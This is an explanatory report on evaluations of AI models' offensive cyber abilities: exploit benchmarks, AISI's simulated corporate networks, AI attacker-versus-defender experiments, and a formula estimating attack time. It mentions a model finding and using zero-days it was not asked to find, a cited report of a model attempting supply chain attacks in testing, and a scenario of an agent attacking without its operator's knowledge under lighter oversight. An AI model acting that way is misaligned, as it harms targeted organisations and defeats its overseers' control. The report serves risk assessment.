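Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench to measure that difference. It contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, Edge and many other applications. For each one, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw. The patch helps a great deal, since it gives the attacker what *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls a roadmap to the flaw. ExploitBench therefore tests almost only the second job, turning a flaw into a working attack.

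The model gets 300 turns, each with some thinking and one action. Software then checks which of the 16 capabilities it has shown. For example, to prove that it can read forbidden memory, the model has to retrieve a random number that the grader has just hidden there. This makes success very difficult to fake, and no human or AI judge has to decide whether an exploit works.

The eight publicly available models in the May 2026 paper routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 escaped V8's sandbox, on a single flaw, and it needed OpenAI's own scaffold to then run code of its choosing. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) puts the count at 21 when it includes additional runs in which the scaffold prompted the model to use its turns well. Anthropic ran its own models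 on the benchmark, but Lee and Brumley verified the results.

Lee was also impressed by how one of the exploits worked. The known attacks on that flaw succeeded only some of the time. Lee had once discussed a more reliable plan with the person who wrote one of those attacks, but they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan, though nobody had published the technique. This is better evidence of sophistication than a high score because it compares the model directly with specialists working on the same flaw.

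### GPT-6 Astra

Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model scored 100 per cent on the benchmark, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so the benchmark can no longer measure further improvement. OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any attempt ended in code execution, so the score means that Astra succeeded at least once on each of the 41 tasks. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

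OpenAI itself distrusted the score because the 41 vulnerabilities were old enough that Astra's training data could have included descriptions of them and of ways to exploit them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different one and used it to break in. This ability would still be useful to a real attacker, since many machines still have old flaws, but it is little evidence of how the model would cope with unfamiliar code.

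OpenAI therefore assembled a second set of 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze reports that Astra scored 39 per cent and Sol 11.5 per cent. Astra's scores on the two sets, 100 and 39 per cent, probably don't measure the same thing, so the difference between them doesn't reliably show how much Astra owed to memory. The first score took the best of five attempts. The second must average over attempts or give partial credit, because 39 per cent of 20 flaws is 7.8. Comparing the two models is safer, since neither could have memorised these flaws, and Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol.

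During this test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Nobody had asked it to find new flaws, and it could not have recalled these from its training. In another internal test, OpenAI set the models 22 challenges involving software like that in its own systems. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the targets and Sol broke one.

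Most of these tests supplied source code, which makers of commercial software often keep secret, but that secrecy may not protect them for long. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out how a program functions from the finished product alone. Its 262 samples were built from 19 private programs that no model could have seen in training. Astra met all six objectives for 99.2 per cent of the samples within four attempts, and Sol did so for 68.7 per cent. Understanding a program is the first step of the loop, though it doesn't guarantee that a model can break the program.

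The most realistic evidence comes from two long experiments on real products. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to compromise a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and gave it the source code for both and standard research tools. The model had web access and could direct up to 64 copies of itself. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. This made the task harder, because a human expert normally chooses where an AI should look and stops it from following dead ends.

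Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the version people use. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours, so that opening a single malicious file was enough to run commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra took 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's rights to complete control, but this attack works only for someone who already has access to the machine. Astra found the flaws used in both attacks itself.

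OpenAI has not named the products because many machines may still be vulnerable, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments. The results also come from Astra without the refusals and filters that ordinary users encounter. Anthropic also reports gains, describing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as stronger overall at cyber tasks than any model it had released before.

### What Irregular found, and what "hardened" means

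The security company Irregular tested Astra separately, under an arrangement with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three sets of tests. FrontierCyber gives a model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal, with no planted flaw and no guarantee that a way in exists. CyScenarioBench tests long, multi-stage attacks, and the Atomic Challenges test single skills.

| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
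|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and databases. One would let anyone with network access to a vulnerable database server run commands on it. Another let a phone app change or delete text messages when it only had permission to read them.

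The difficulty grades are predictions, and not very good ones, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. The Elite challenges probably do mark a real limit, although there were only seven, so failing all of them could be partly bad luck. If they had been no harder for Astra than the Hard ones, it would have failed all seven only about 3 per cent of the time.

Astra was much better than Sol at breaking into systems but hardly any better at evading detection, which suggests that the two skills do not improve together. The 52 per cent figure is a rough estimate, though, because evasion is only one of three skills tested in a set of 22 tasks.

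Irregular observed no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, but OpenAI concluded that Astra can break many well-protected systems without human guidance and placed it at the "Critical" level of its own risk scale. The apparent contradiction arises partly because the two companies use "hardened" differently.

OpenAI seems to use "hardened target" to mean a widely used product with strong defences in its normal, up-to-date form. Irregular appears to use "fully" to set a stricter standard for success. In one of Irregular's tests, Astra ran its own code inside a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had switched off the browser's content sandbox. Irregular pointed out that a complete attack would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

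Definitions can't fully explain the different results, because the browser attack in OpenAI's experiment escaped the sandbox of an official release, which looks like a success by Irregular's standard too. Differences in targets and effort are a likelier explanation. OpenAI let up to 64 copies work for 41 hours with the full source code, and another product or a smaller budget could easily have given another result. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding also warns against merging the two sets of results.

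Astra can sometimes defeat the best-protected software in common use, given enough time and information, but it can't do so on demand. OpenAI's two published experiments aren't enough to support its word "many". Irregular's zero-days in other kinds of product make the claim plausible, but it is still a judgement. Neither company reported an attack on a hardened organisation, such as a bank with security staff watching its network. Even a flawless exploit that gets an intruder into one of the bank's computers may set off an alarm.

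### Flaws in the mathematics of encryption

AI has also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. These weaknesses are in the cryptographic method itself, so even a program that implements the method correctly has them.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Mythos Preview had helped researchers weaken HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and improve an attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK result is easier to check. Anyone can run the attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers the secret key. The AES result is a claimed saving in an attack that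 nobody can run, so experts have to check the reasoning themselves, or have a computer check a formal proof and then make sure the proof is of the right statement.

Results that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 caused much more alarm. A large quantum computer, if anyone built one, would break today's most common encryption, and the world is gradually replacing it with methods that should resist such a machine. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The lattices in these standards have a special structure that makes the standards efficient, and an unreleased Claude model found a quantum method that exploits it.

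The new method is faster than older attacks only on keys longer than anyone uses. The work it needs grows much more slowly with key length than experts had thought possible, but it starts from an enormous base. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the panel, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall well short of breaking the weakest versions of the two standards.

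The papers therefore threaten confidence in the standards more than the data those standards protect. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether the improved versions will ever work at practical sizes. It advises continuing to replace the old encryption, which a quantum computer could break with far less effort, and developing alternatives based on different mathematics. The other three papers were reassuring, since they strengthened the case for lattices without the special structure. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes a cryptocurrency executive who dismissed the affair in the words of the headline. That is a fair comment on the immediate risk to people's savings that week, but it is hard to defend as a judgment of what AI can do, because the model found something new in a problem that specialists had studied for years.

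A separate discovery may matter more, but few details are public. On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's papers. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, and he referred questions about the discoverer to the NSA. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

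Statements by American officials seemed to conflict. Three agencies, including the NSA, jointly said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA separately called the threat significant and urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to new encryption at once. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offered a way to reconcile the two. Spies already collect encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it years later, so encryption that will hold for five more years is good enough for a card payment but not for an informant's name, which must stay secret for longer.

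Cryptography is seldom the weak point in the break-ins that this risk is mostly about. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* said that attackers very rarely attack even bad cryptography, because it is easier to attack the software around it. An intruder who controls a computer can read its messages before it encrypts them. A practical break in a common algorithm would still be unusually hard to repair. Many applications and devices carry their own copy of the cryptography, so organisations would have to update each separately, which can take years, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

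## Carrying an attack through a whole network

An exploit usually gives an intruder access to one computer, which is seldom the one he wants. The attackers who entered Equifax through a complaints portal still had to get from there to the records of 147 million people. An AI agent doing this alone has to complete dozens of steps in a workable order, and until recently agents were much worse at that than at single tasks. In April 2025 the training company Hack The Box set AI teams against 403 human teams. The AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as the people did. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that the people far outperformed them on the final challenges, which needed several steps.

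### Why long attacks fail

Errors compound over the course of a long attack. Suppose an agent must get 32 steps right to complete an attack, and it gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19 per cent. For an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, the chance is about 72 per cent. A test of single tasks would barely distinguish these two agents, yet the second finishes almost four times as many attacks. This is one reason a model can seem to acquire the ability to carry out whole attacks quite suddenly.

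In practice agents do better than this calculation suggests, because they can retry. A failed login takes a few seconds, and the agent can read the error message and try something else. If the 95 per cent agent gets a second attempt at every step, both attempts at a step fail only once in 400 times, and the agent finishes about 92 per cent of its attacks.

That figure assumes that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, that the agent notices when it has failed, and that failing does no harm. At least one of these assumptions is often false. An agent that doesn't know how to do something will probably fail at the tenth attempt too. It may mistake a failure for a success and build on it, and the error becomes apparent ten steps later. Some failed attempts crash the target or lock the account. Steps also differ in difficulty, and a single step that the agent can't do will stop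 the attack, however good the agent is at the other 31.

Agents tend to have more trouble extending a compromise than gaining the first foothold. *RangeFactory* (2026) reports this pattern in tests on 287 attack chains, which its system built by joining known vulnerabilities. The agents succeeded more often when they had more information about the task, and larger networks took them more work. Some newer tests reward recovery from failed steps. CyScenarioBench checks whether a model can adapt after an intermediate step goes wrong, and Irregular found GPT-6 Astra about twice as successful on it as its predecessor.

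### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI has built a series of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks. The best known is The Last Ones, a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The AI agent starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

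In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The seven unfinished runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, a little over halfway. If every step were equally hard and any failure ended the run, a model that finished 3 runs in 10 would be getting each step right about 96 per cent of the time.

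A later version of the same model finished 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With only ten runs each, this difference is weak evidence that one model is better than the other. If two models each had a 50% chance of finishing any given run, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

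Cooling Tower is better evidence that the later version had improved. This seven-step range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never finished it. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure showed little about how it would handle industrial equipment. The later version finished the range in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had finished before.

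The number of steps in an attack is a poor guide to its difficulty, because the people who design a range decide what counts as one step. Finishing Cooling Tower's seven-step attack 3 times in 10 corresponds to a success rate of only about 84 per cent per step, so its steps must be harder on average, or larger, than those of The Last Ones.

It can also be hard to tell why an agent stops. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from its progress whether it lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task. If it lacked the skill, it might need only one new technique, perhaps supplied by a human helper, but an agent that loses track of long tasks will do so on other networks too.

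Neither range had defenders or defensive software, and agents weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access. By July, The Last Ones was becoming too easy to be a useful test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

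### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, comes much closer to a hardened organisation. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the range with the US security company SpecterOps, and Britain's NCSC helped to review its security.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the fullest account of the design. The company has three domains, for its corporate, management and research computers. Each is a separate "forest" in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions on a Windows network, so an administrator of one does not automatically have rights in another. Administrators do their privileged work on a dedicated computer. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection software looks for malicious activity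 on the machines.

The builders of The Last Ones planted a route to the goal, so they knew one existed. Nobody planted one in Zero Energy, and according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, NCSC's reviewers did not find a complete route in the design. An agent could therefore have used its whole budget on a network that had no route to the goal.

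The agents began on a machine with standard hacking tools and a network connection, but no password for any of the company's accounts. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research domain. To prove it, they had to recover the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the domain's built-in administrator account. AISI told them only the goal.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median run of GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes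 and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Many headlines gave only this fastest time, rounded to five hours.

These results are unlikely to be luck, even with so few runs. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78 per cent, its chance of succeeding 12 times in a row would be only about one in twenty. The results also surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that it had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

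How the models worked may matter more than their score. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools when the available ones did not work. They drew on cryptography and operating system internals, and combined what they had learned on different machines. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI described the work as original and experimental security research. Models use a similar loop of reading and testing to find flaws in a single program, but here the experiments covered a whole network and one run lasted most of a day.

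### How far the Zero Energy result can be trusted

The most serious caveat is that the agents could skip the first stage of the intrusion. AISI meant them to start outside the company and break into its exposed machines first, but a mistake in the range's router settings let them pass off their connections as internal ones. They could then directly reach protected services and the servers that control the domains, though they still had no passwords. Security testers call such a starting point "assumed compromise" because the test examines what an attacker could do after getting in. The Astra models may well have been able to break in from outside, but these runs can't show whether they could.

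AISI had also switched off a Windows protection, virtualization-based security, because it did not work well inside a simulated machine. One of its features, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets away from the rest of the system. Moving from machine to machine may have been easier without it. The machines also lacked security updates issued since the start of September, so they were more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Real companies commonly have this weakness too.

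The endpoint software ran automatically, but no person or AI investigated its alerts or removed the intruder. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which limit who could repeat the attack but do not make the models less capable.

Other differences from a real company could make the result an overestimate or an underestimate. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins. Agents that can defeat a local Windows network may do better or worse against these cloud services. The simulated company also had no employees who reuse passwords or open attachments, and no forgotten old servers, all of which help intruders. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look anything up.

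AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. This is probably right about the models' general skill. It is less convincing about the network AISI set out to build, because the router did not work as planned and the agents attacked an easier version. With a working router, they might have needed longer or failed some runs.

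Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the NCSC, took a similar view of what the test could prove. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh said the results did not show that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. These judgements are compatible, since Zero Energy may be more secure than many of the networks the NCSC sees. An agent that cannot break into the best-defended companies could still do a great deal of damage to others.

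### Where agents lose the thread

AI systems appeared much less capable in a broader set of tests six months earlier. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, of which 43 were part of an attack path and 113 were decoys. Some networks had anti-virus software, fake services meant to lure intruders, or a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity.

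The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, completed 31.7 per cent of the tasks that involved spreading through a network. None of the other five systems completed much more than 15 per cent. In one network, GPT-5.5 took over a machine at the edge, found an administrator's login in a database, used it to get into a second machine, and from there reached a third section of the network. It then failed to find the credentials it needed for the last server.

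When Liu and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, GPT-5.5's score rose only to 43.9 per cent. Three attempts would have solved about 68 per cent if all the tasks had been equally hard and every failure had been bad luck. Much of the shortfall must come from tasks that the agent failed repeatedly.

Luck still played a large part in individual runs. In one attempt on a network, GPT-5.5 failed to exploit a vulnerable service with a standard toolkit. In another attempt on the same network, it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine. An agent this erratic would be more useful to a criminal with many possible victims than to a spy who has a single target.

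The recurring failures came more from poor judgement than from a lack of technical skill. Agents spent many steps on machines that had no useful weakness, where an experienced tester would have moved on. They also did not read what they had captured. In one task, the agent had to break into a company wiki, search it for a login to the company's code store, read the source code of another program there, and find a new flaw in that program. The agents got into the wiki but did not search it properly, so they never found the login. Every system failed this task, and so did PentestGPT-V2, an agent with a scaffold designed specifically for security testing.

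Giving GPT-5.5 a map of the network and details of its weaknesses raised the model's average success rate on the tasks to only 46.3 per cent.

The gap between 31.7 per cent here and a perfect score on Zero Energy has several possible causes. GPT-5.5 is an older model than either Astra. Liu and colleagues also limited each run to 500 steps and two hours, which would have cut off all of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. Their networks did not include Windows domains, the focus of AISI's test, so the two tests may partly measure different skills. The simplest way to find out would be to run the Astra models on the eight networks with a longer time limit, which is feasible because Liu and colleagues have published the networks.

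### AI attackers against AI defenders

Most of these tests have no defender. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) includes one. Many of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops AI for security work, and one works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the simulated networks. They have a commercial interest in AI defence, though their results are not very favourable to it.

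The attacker in all 20 experiments was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model made by Alias Robotics. The defender had half an hour to secure the network before the attack began, and the two then worked against each other for about five and a half hours.

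The study used two networks. One belonged to a simulated technology company and had about 20 machines, many of them with default passwords. Attackers won all ten experiments there and took over between 2 and 12 machines. The other network was a military exercise with about 15 machines belonging to two organisations, and had strict barriers between its sections. The study counts all ten experiments on it as successful defences or draws, although in one the attacker took two machines, but only after the defender's session had ended.

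Balassone and colleagues defined a compromise as control of the domain or of at least three machines. They counted one of the company experiments as a win for the attacker even though the defender had confined the attacker to two firewalls. That leaves nine clear wins out of ten, which would support much the same conclusion.

Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference to the layout of the networks, since it persisted whichever group the attacker imitated and whichever model defended. This is plausible, but the networks differed in other ways, including the unchanged passwords. Earlier work on the same two ranges also casts doubt on how much the defenders contributed. An AI attacker with no opponent needed about 4 hours to take over the company network and about 48 hours, over several sessions, to take over the military one. In five and a half hours, it would probably have failed to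 take the military network even undefended. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating the same scans well before the end. Even so, the barriers in the network did most to stop the attackers, and the experiments can't show whether they would stop one with several days.

On the company network, preparing beforehand helped the defenders more than watching for attacks, and changing the passwords on their security tools helped most. Where they hadn't done this, the attackers used those tools against them. In eight of the ten experiments, the attackers took over the defender's system for managing computers remotely and sent commands through it, which looked like normal administration. As defenders, the copies of Opus 4.6 changed more passwords than alias2-mini did and lost fewer machines, an average of 4.6 compared with 9.8 for alias2-mini.

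Detecting the attacker early did not protect any of the defenders. The quickest defender noticed the intrusion after about 8 minutes, but the attacker still took 12 machines, including the defender's own. In three other company experiments the defender never noticed the attacker, who in one case controlled the whole domain within 84 minutes. Some defenders also made their own situation worse. One left a password in a readable file while trying to secure the workstations, and the attacker found it. Others locked themselves out.

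The attackers were also clumsy. On the military network they guessed passwords tens of thousands of times, and in no experiment did they encrypt their communications or clean up their traces, although several of the groups they were imitating are known for doing so. Opus 4.6, which on average completed only half the steps of The Last Ones, was also well behind the best models by the end of 2026. The attack on the military network might have succeeded with a stronger attacker, and a stronger defender might have stopped the one on the company.

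### What nobody has tested yet

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a test of the newest models against a competent security team. The risk of being noticed compounds with each action, as the risk of making a mistake does. Suppose that each action has a 2 per cent chance of alerting someone who then stops the attack. An agent that takes 32 actions has about a 52 per cent chance of finishing without being stopped. If it needs two attempts at every step, it takes 64 actions and its chance falls to about 27 per cent. An unreliable agent that succeeds on an undefended range by retrying may therefore be caught when a security team is watching.

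Existing evidence suggests that agents leave many signs of their attacks. The agents Liu and colleagues tested repeatedly set off decoys and left warnings in the logs, though they could also alter a malicious file after anti-virus software had deleted it. GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at Irregular's evasion tasks, despite improving in other areas. According to Diario TI, Haigh expects attacks by the newest models to be detectable but points out that this helps only if defenders react in time. An agent that needs a median of 15 hours gives an alert team plenty of time to respond, but gives much less to a company whose only administrator is away for the weekend.

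Zero Energy also ended when the agent recovered one password hash. A spy would still have to find the valuable research, copy it out and perhaps stay hidden for months. A saboteur would have to understand what the machines do. These last stages depend on knowledge of the particular victim, and Liu and colleagues found that agents were weak at searching captured machines for that kind of information.

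AISI plans to fix the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and run it from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which should show how much the router mistake helped. It also plans to test models from other companies, since only OpenAI's have attempted the range so far. AISI has not measured how much the models would help a human attacker, who could tell the agent which machines to ignore and which documents to read.

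## Speed, copies and cost

GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network in a median of 15.4 hours, for $168. An attacker who wanted a second human expert of that skill would have to find and pay one. An AI model is a file, so anyone who can run it can also run a thousand equally skilled copies if they can get enough computers.

### How one agent becomes many

Copies of an AI system can work together on one target or each take a different one, and they do not need sleep. A test on a live university network compared several AI agents with ten security professionals. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* reports that one agent, ARTEMIS, ran an average of nearly three sub-agents at a time, while the people worked on one thing at a time. In a ten-hour period, only ARTEMIS was still finding vulnerabilities after eight and a half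 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 stopped after 17 minutes in one scaffold and within two hours in another, so how long an agent keeps working depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

Agents have since become better at working together. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. In July 2026, hundreds of agents divided up the work of attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days.

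Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mainly add speed, and that their benefit shrinks very quickly on harder problems. If so, running more copies helps most against easy targets. If no copy can complete one step of an intrusion, a thousand copies will probably all fail at that step. Waiting for human approval can also slow the agents down. Saxe told ChinaTalk that many military operations wait for someone to decide whether to engage a target. One person could direct a large number of agents, but only if that person stopped approving each attack.

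### Attack calendar time

A formula from 2023 estimates how long AI agents would need for the kind of attack that states carry out:

T = W / (N × V × F)

T is the attack calendar time, in hours from start to finish. W is the workload, in hours of skilled human labour. N is the number of copies, and V is how many times faster than a person each one works. F is the share of the agents' actions that goes into the attack. An agent that attacks without its operator's knowledge has to spend most of its time on its assigned work, so its F is small. A criminal who runs the agents himself can set F to 1, which gives T = W / (N × V).

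The table applies the formula to a workload of 10,000 hours. The original estimate did not include attackers who run their own copies.

| Situation | N | V | F | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training, under close watch | 10 | 5 | 0.001 | 23 years |
| In use, under lighter watch | 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 83 days |
| Run by the attacker himself | 100 | 5 | 1 | 20 hours |
| "Strong superintelligence" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 6 minutes |

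The formula's author counted an attack as feasible if it took between 1 and 100 days. That range is a definition and gives little indication of what to expect. It leaves out the worst cases, attacks lasting minutes or hours, because the author found it hard to think of any way to stop them. One of the original examples also wrongly gives 100 hours for ten copies working at ten times human speed with F at 0.01, when the formula gives 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

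The workload, W, is mostly guesswork. The estimate is based on the SolarWinds operation of 2019 and 2020, in which Russian state hackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used business software. Technology executives told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had taken part, but their companies were among the victims and had a motive to exaggerate. The author assumed 200 engineers working 40-hour weeks for eight weeks, or 64,000 hours in total, and settled on 10,000 hours as a lower bound for attacks of this kind. If W is off by a factor of ten, T changes by the same factor.

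A more serious problem is that the formula treats the work as perfectly divisible. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 hours has to be done in sequence because each step needs the result of the one before. At five times human speed, those 1,000 hours of work take 200 hours however many copies there are. A hundred copies finish the other 9,000 hours of work in 18 hours, so the attack takes about nine days instead of 20 hours, and a million more copies would save less than a day.

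Some of the time an attack takes is spent waiting for other people to act. The SolarWinds attackers were testing code by October 2019, but their victims did not install the infected update until the following spring. Running more copies of an AI system would not have made those customers update sooner.

The formula also assumes that agents have roughly the same mix of skills as people, which today's agents do not. They can be excellent at writing exploits and poor at noticing which captured document matters, so the agent time needed to match an hour of human labour varies greatly by task. The formula is useful for showing how much oversight matters to an attack that nobody ordered, since raising F from 0.01 to 1 makes the attack a hundred times faster, but treating its output as a forecast would be a mistake.

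### Trying again

Running many copies also lets an attacker succeed even if most tries fail. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, succeeded in 30 per cent of its tries at The Last Ones. At that rate, the probability that ten independent tries all fail is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 3 per cent, so the probability of at least one success is about 97 per cent.

The weak assumption is that the tries are independent. Suppose the agent can never break into half of all networks, and succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the rest. Its average is still 0.3 per try, but ten tries on a randomly chosen network now succeed only about 50 per cent of the time. If it always succeeds on 30 per cent of networks and never on the others, nine extra tries add nothing. Copies of one model are especially likely to fail on the same networks because they share the same blind spots. Letting the copies communicate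 may make this worse, since Understanding AI warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink.

Detection also lowers the attacker's chance of getting in. If tries are again independent, and each failure carries a 10 per cent chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good, the chance of getting in falls from 97 to about 80 per cent. If the defenders notice half of all failures, it falls to 46 per cent.

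An attacker who doesn't care which company he robs can avoid much of this by moving on to another victim after each failure.

### A thousand networks for $168,000

The second illustration multiplies the cost and time of the median Zero Energy run by 1,000, one run for each network, which gives $168,000 and 15,400 hours of work. A single agent would need about 21 months. A thousand agents starting together, one per network, would finish half the networks within 15.4 hours and the rest later.

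This estimate is too simple in several ways, most of which make it too low. The total depends on the average cost of a run, and a few very long runs would raise the average above the median. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time on Zero Energy. If it broke into only three networks in ten, the attacker would get 300 networks for the same money, at $560 each. Real networks differ from one another, and some, unlike Zero Energy, have people responding to alerts.

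An attack involves more than the intrusion itself. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports successes that cost less than $1 each, but notes that this excludes the cost of building the agent and adapting it to a target. Attackers also need servers to hide behind, and one Chinese group had more than 100 in the United States alone. They then have to choose victims, find something worth stealing and turn it into money, and negotiating 1,000 ransoms would take a lot of work even with help from AI.

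But the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter over the past three years, or about thirteenfold a year, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the cost of hacking followed that trend, the same thousand runs would cost about $13,000 after one year. An attacker using stolen accounts would pay even less.

Money therefore looks like a weak limit on profitable crime. If the true cost were ten times the simple sum, attacking each network would still cost under $1,700, and single companies have paid ransoms of several million dollars. Money may matter more to an attacker who wants to do damage without expecting income from it.

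### What a larger token budget buys

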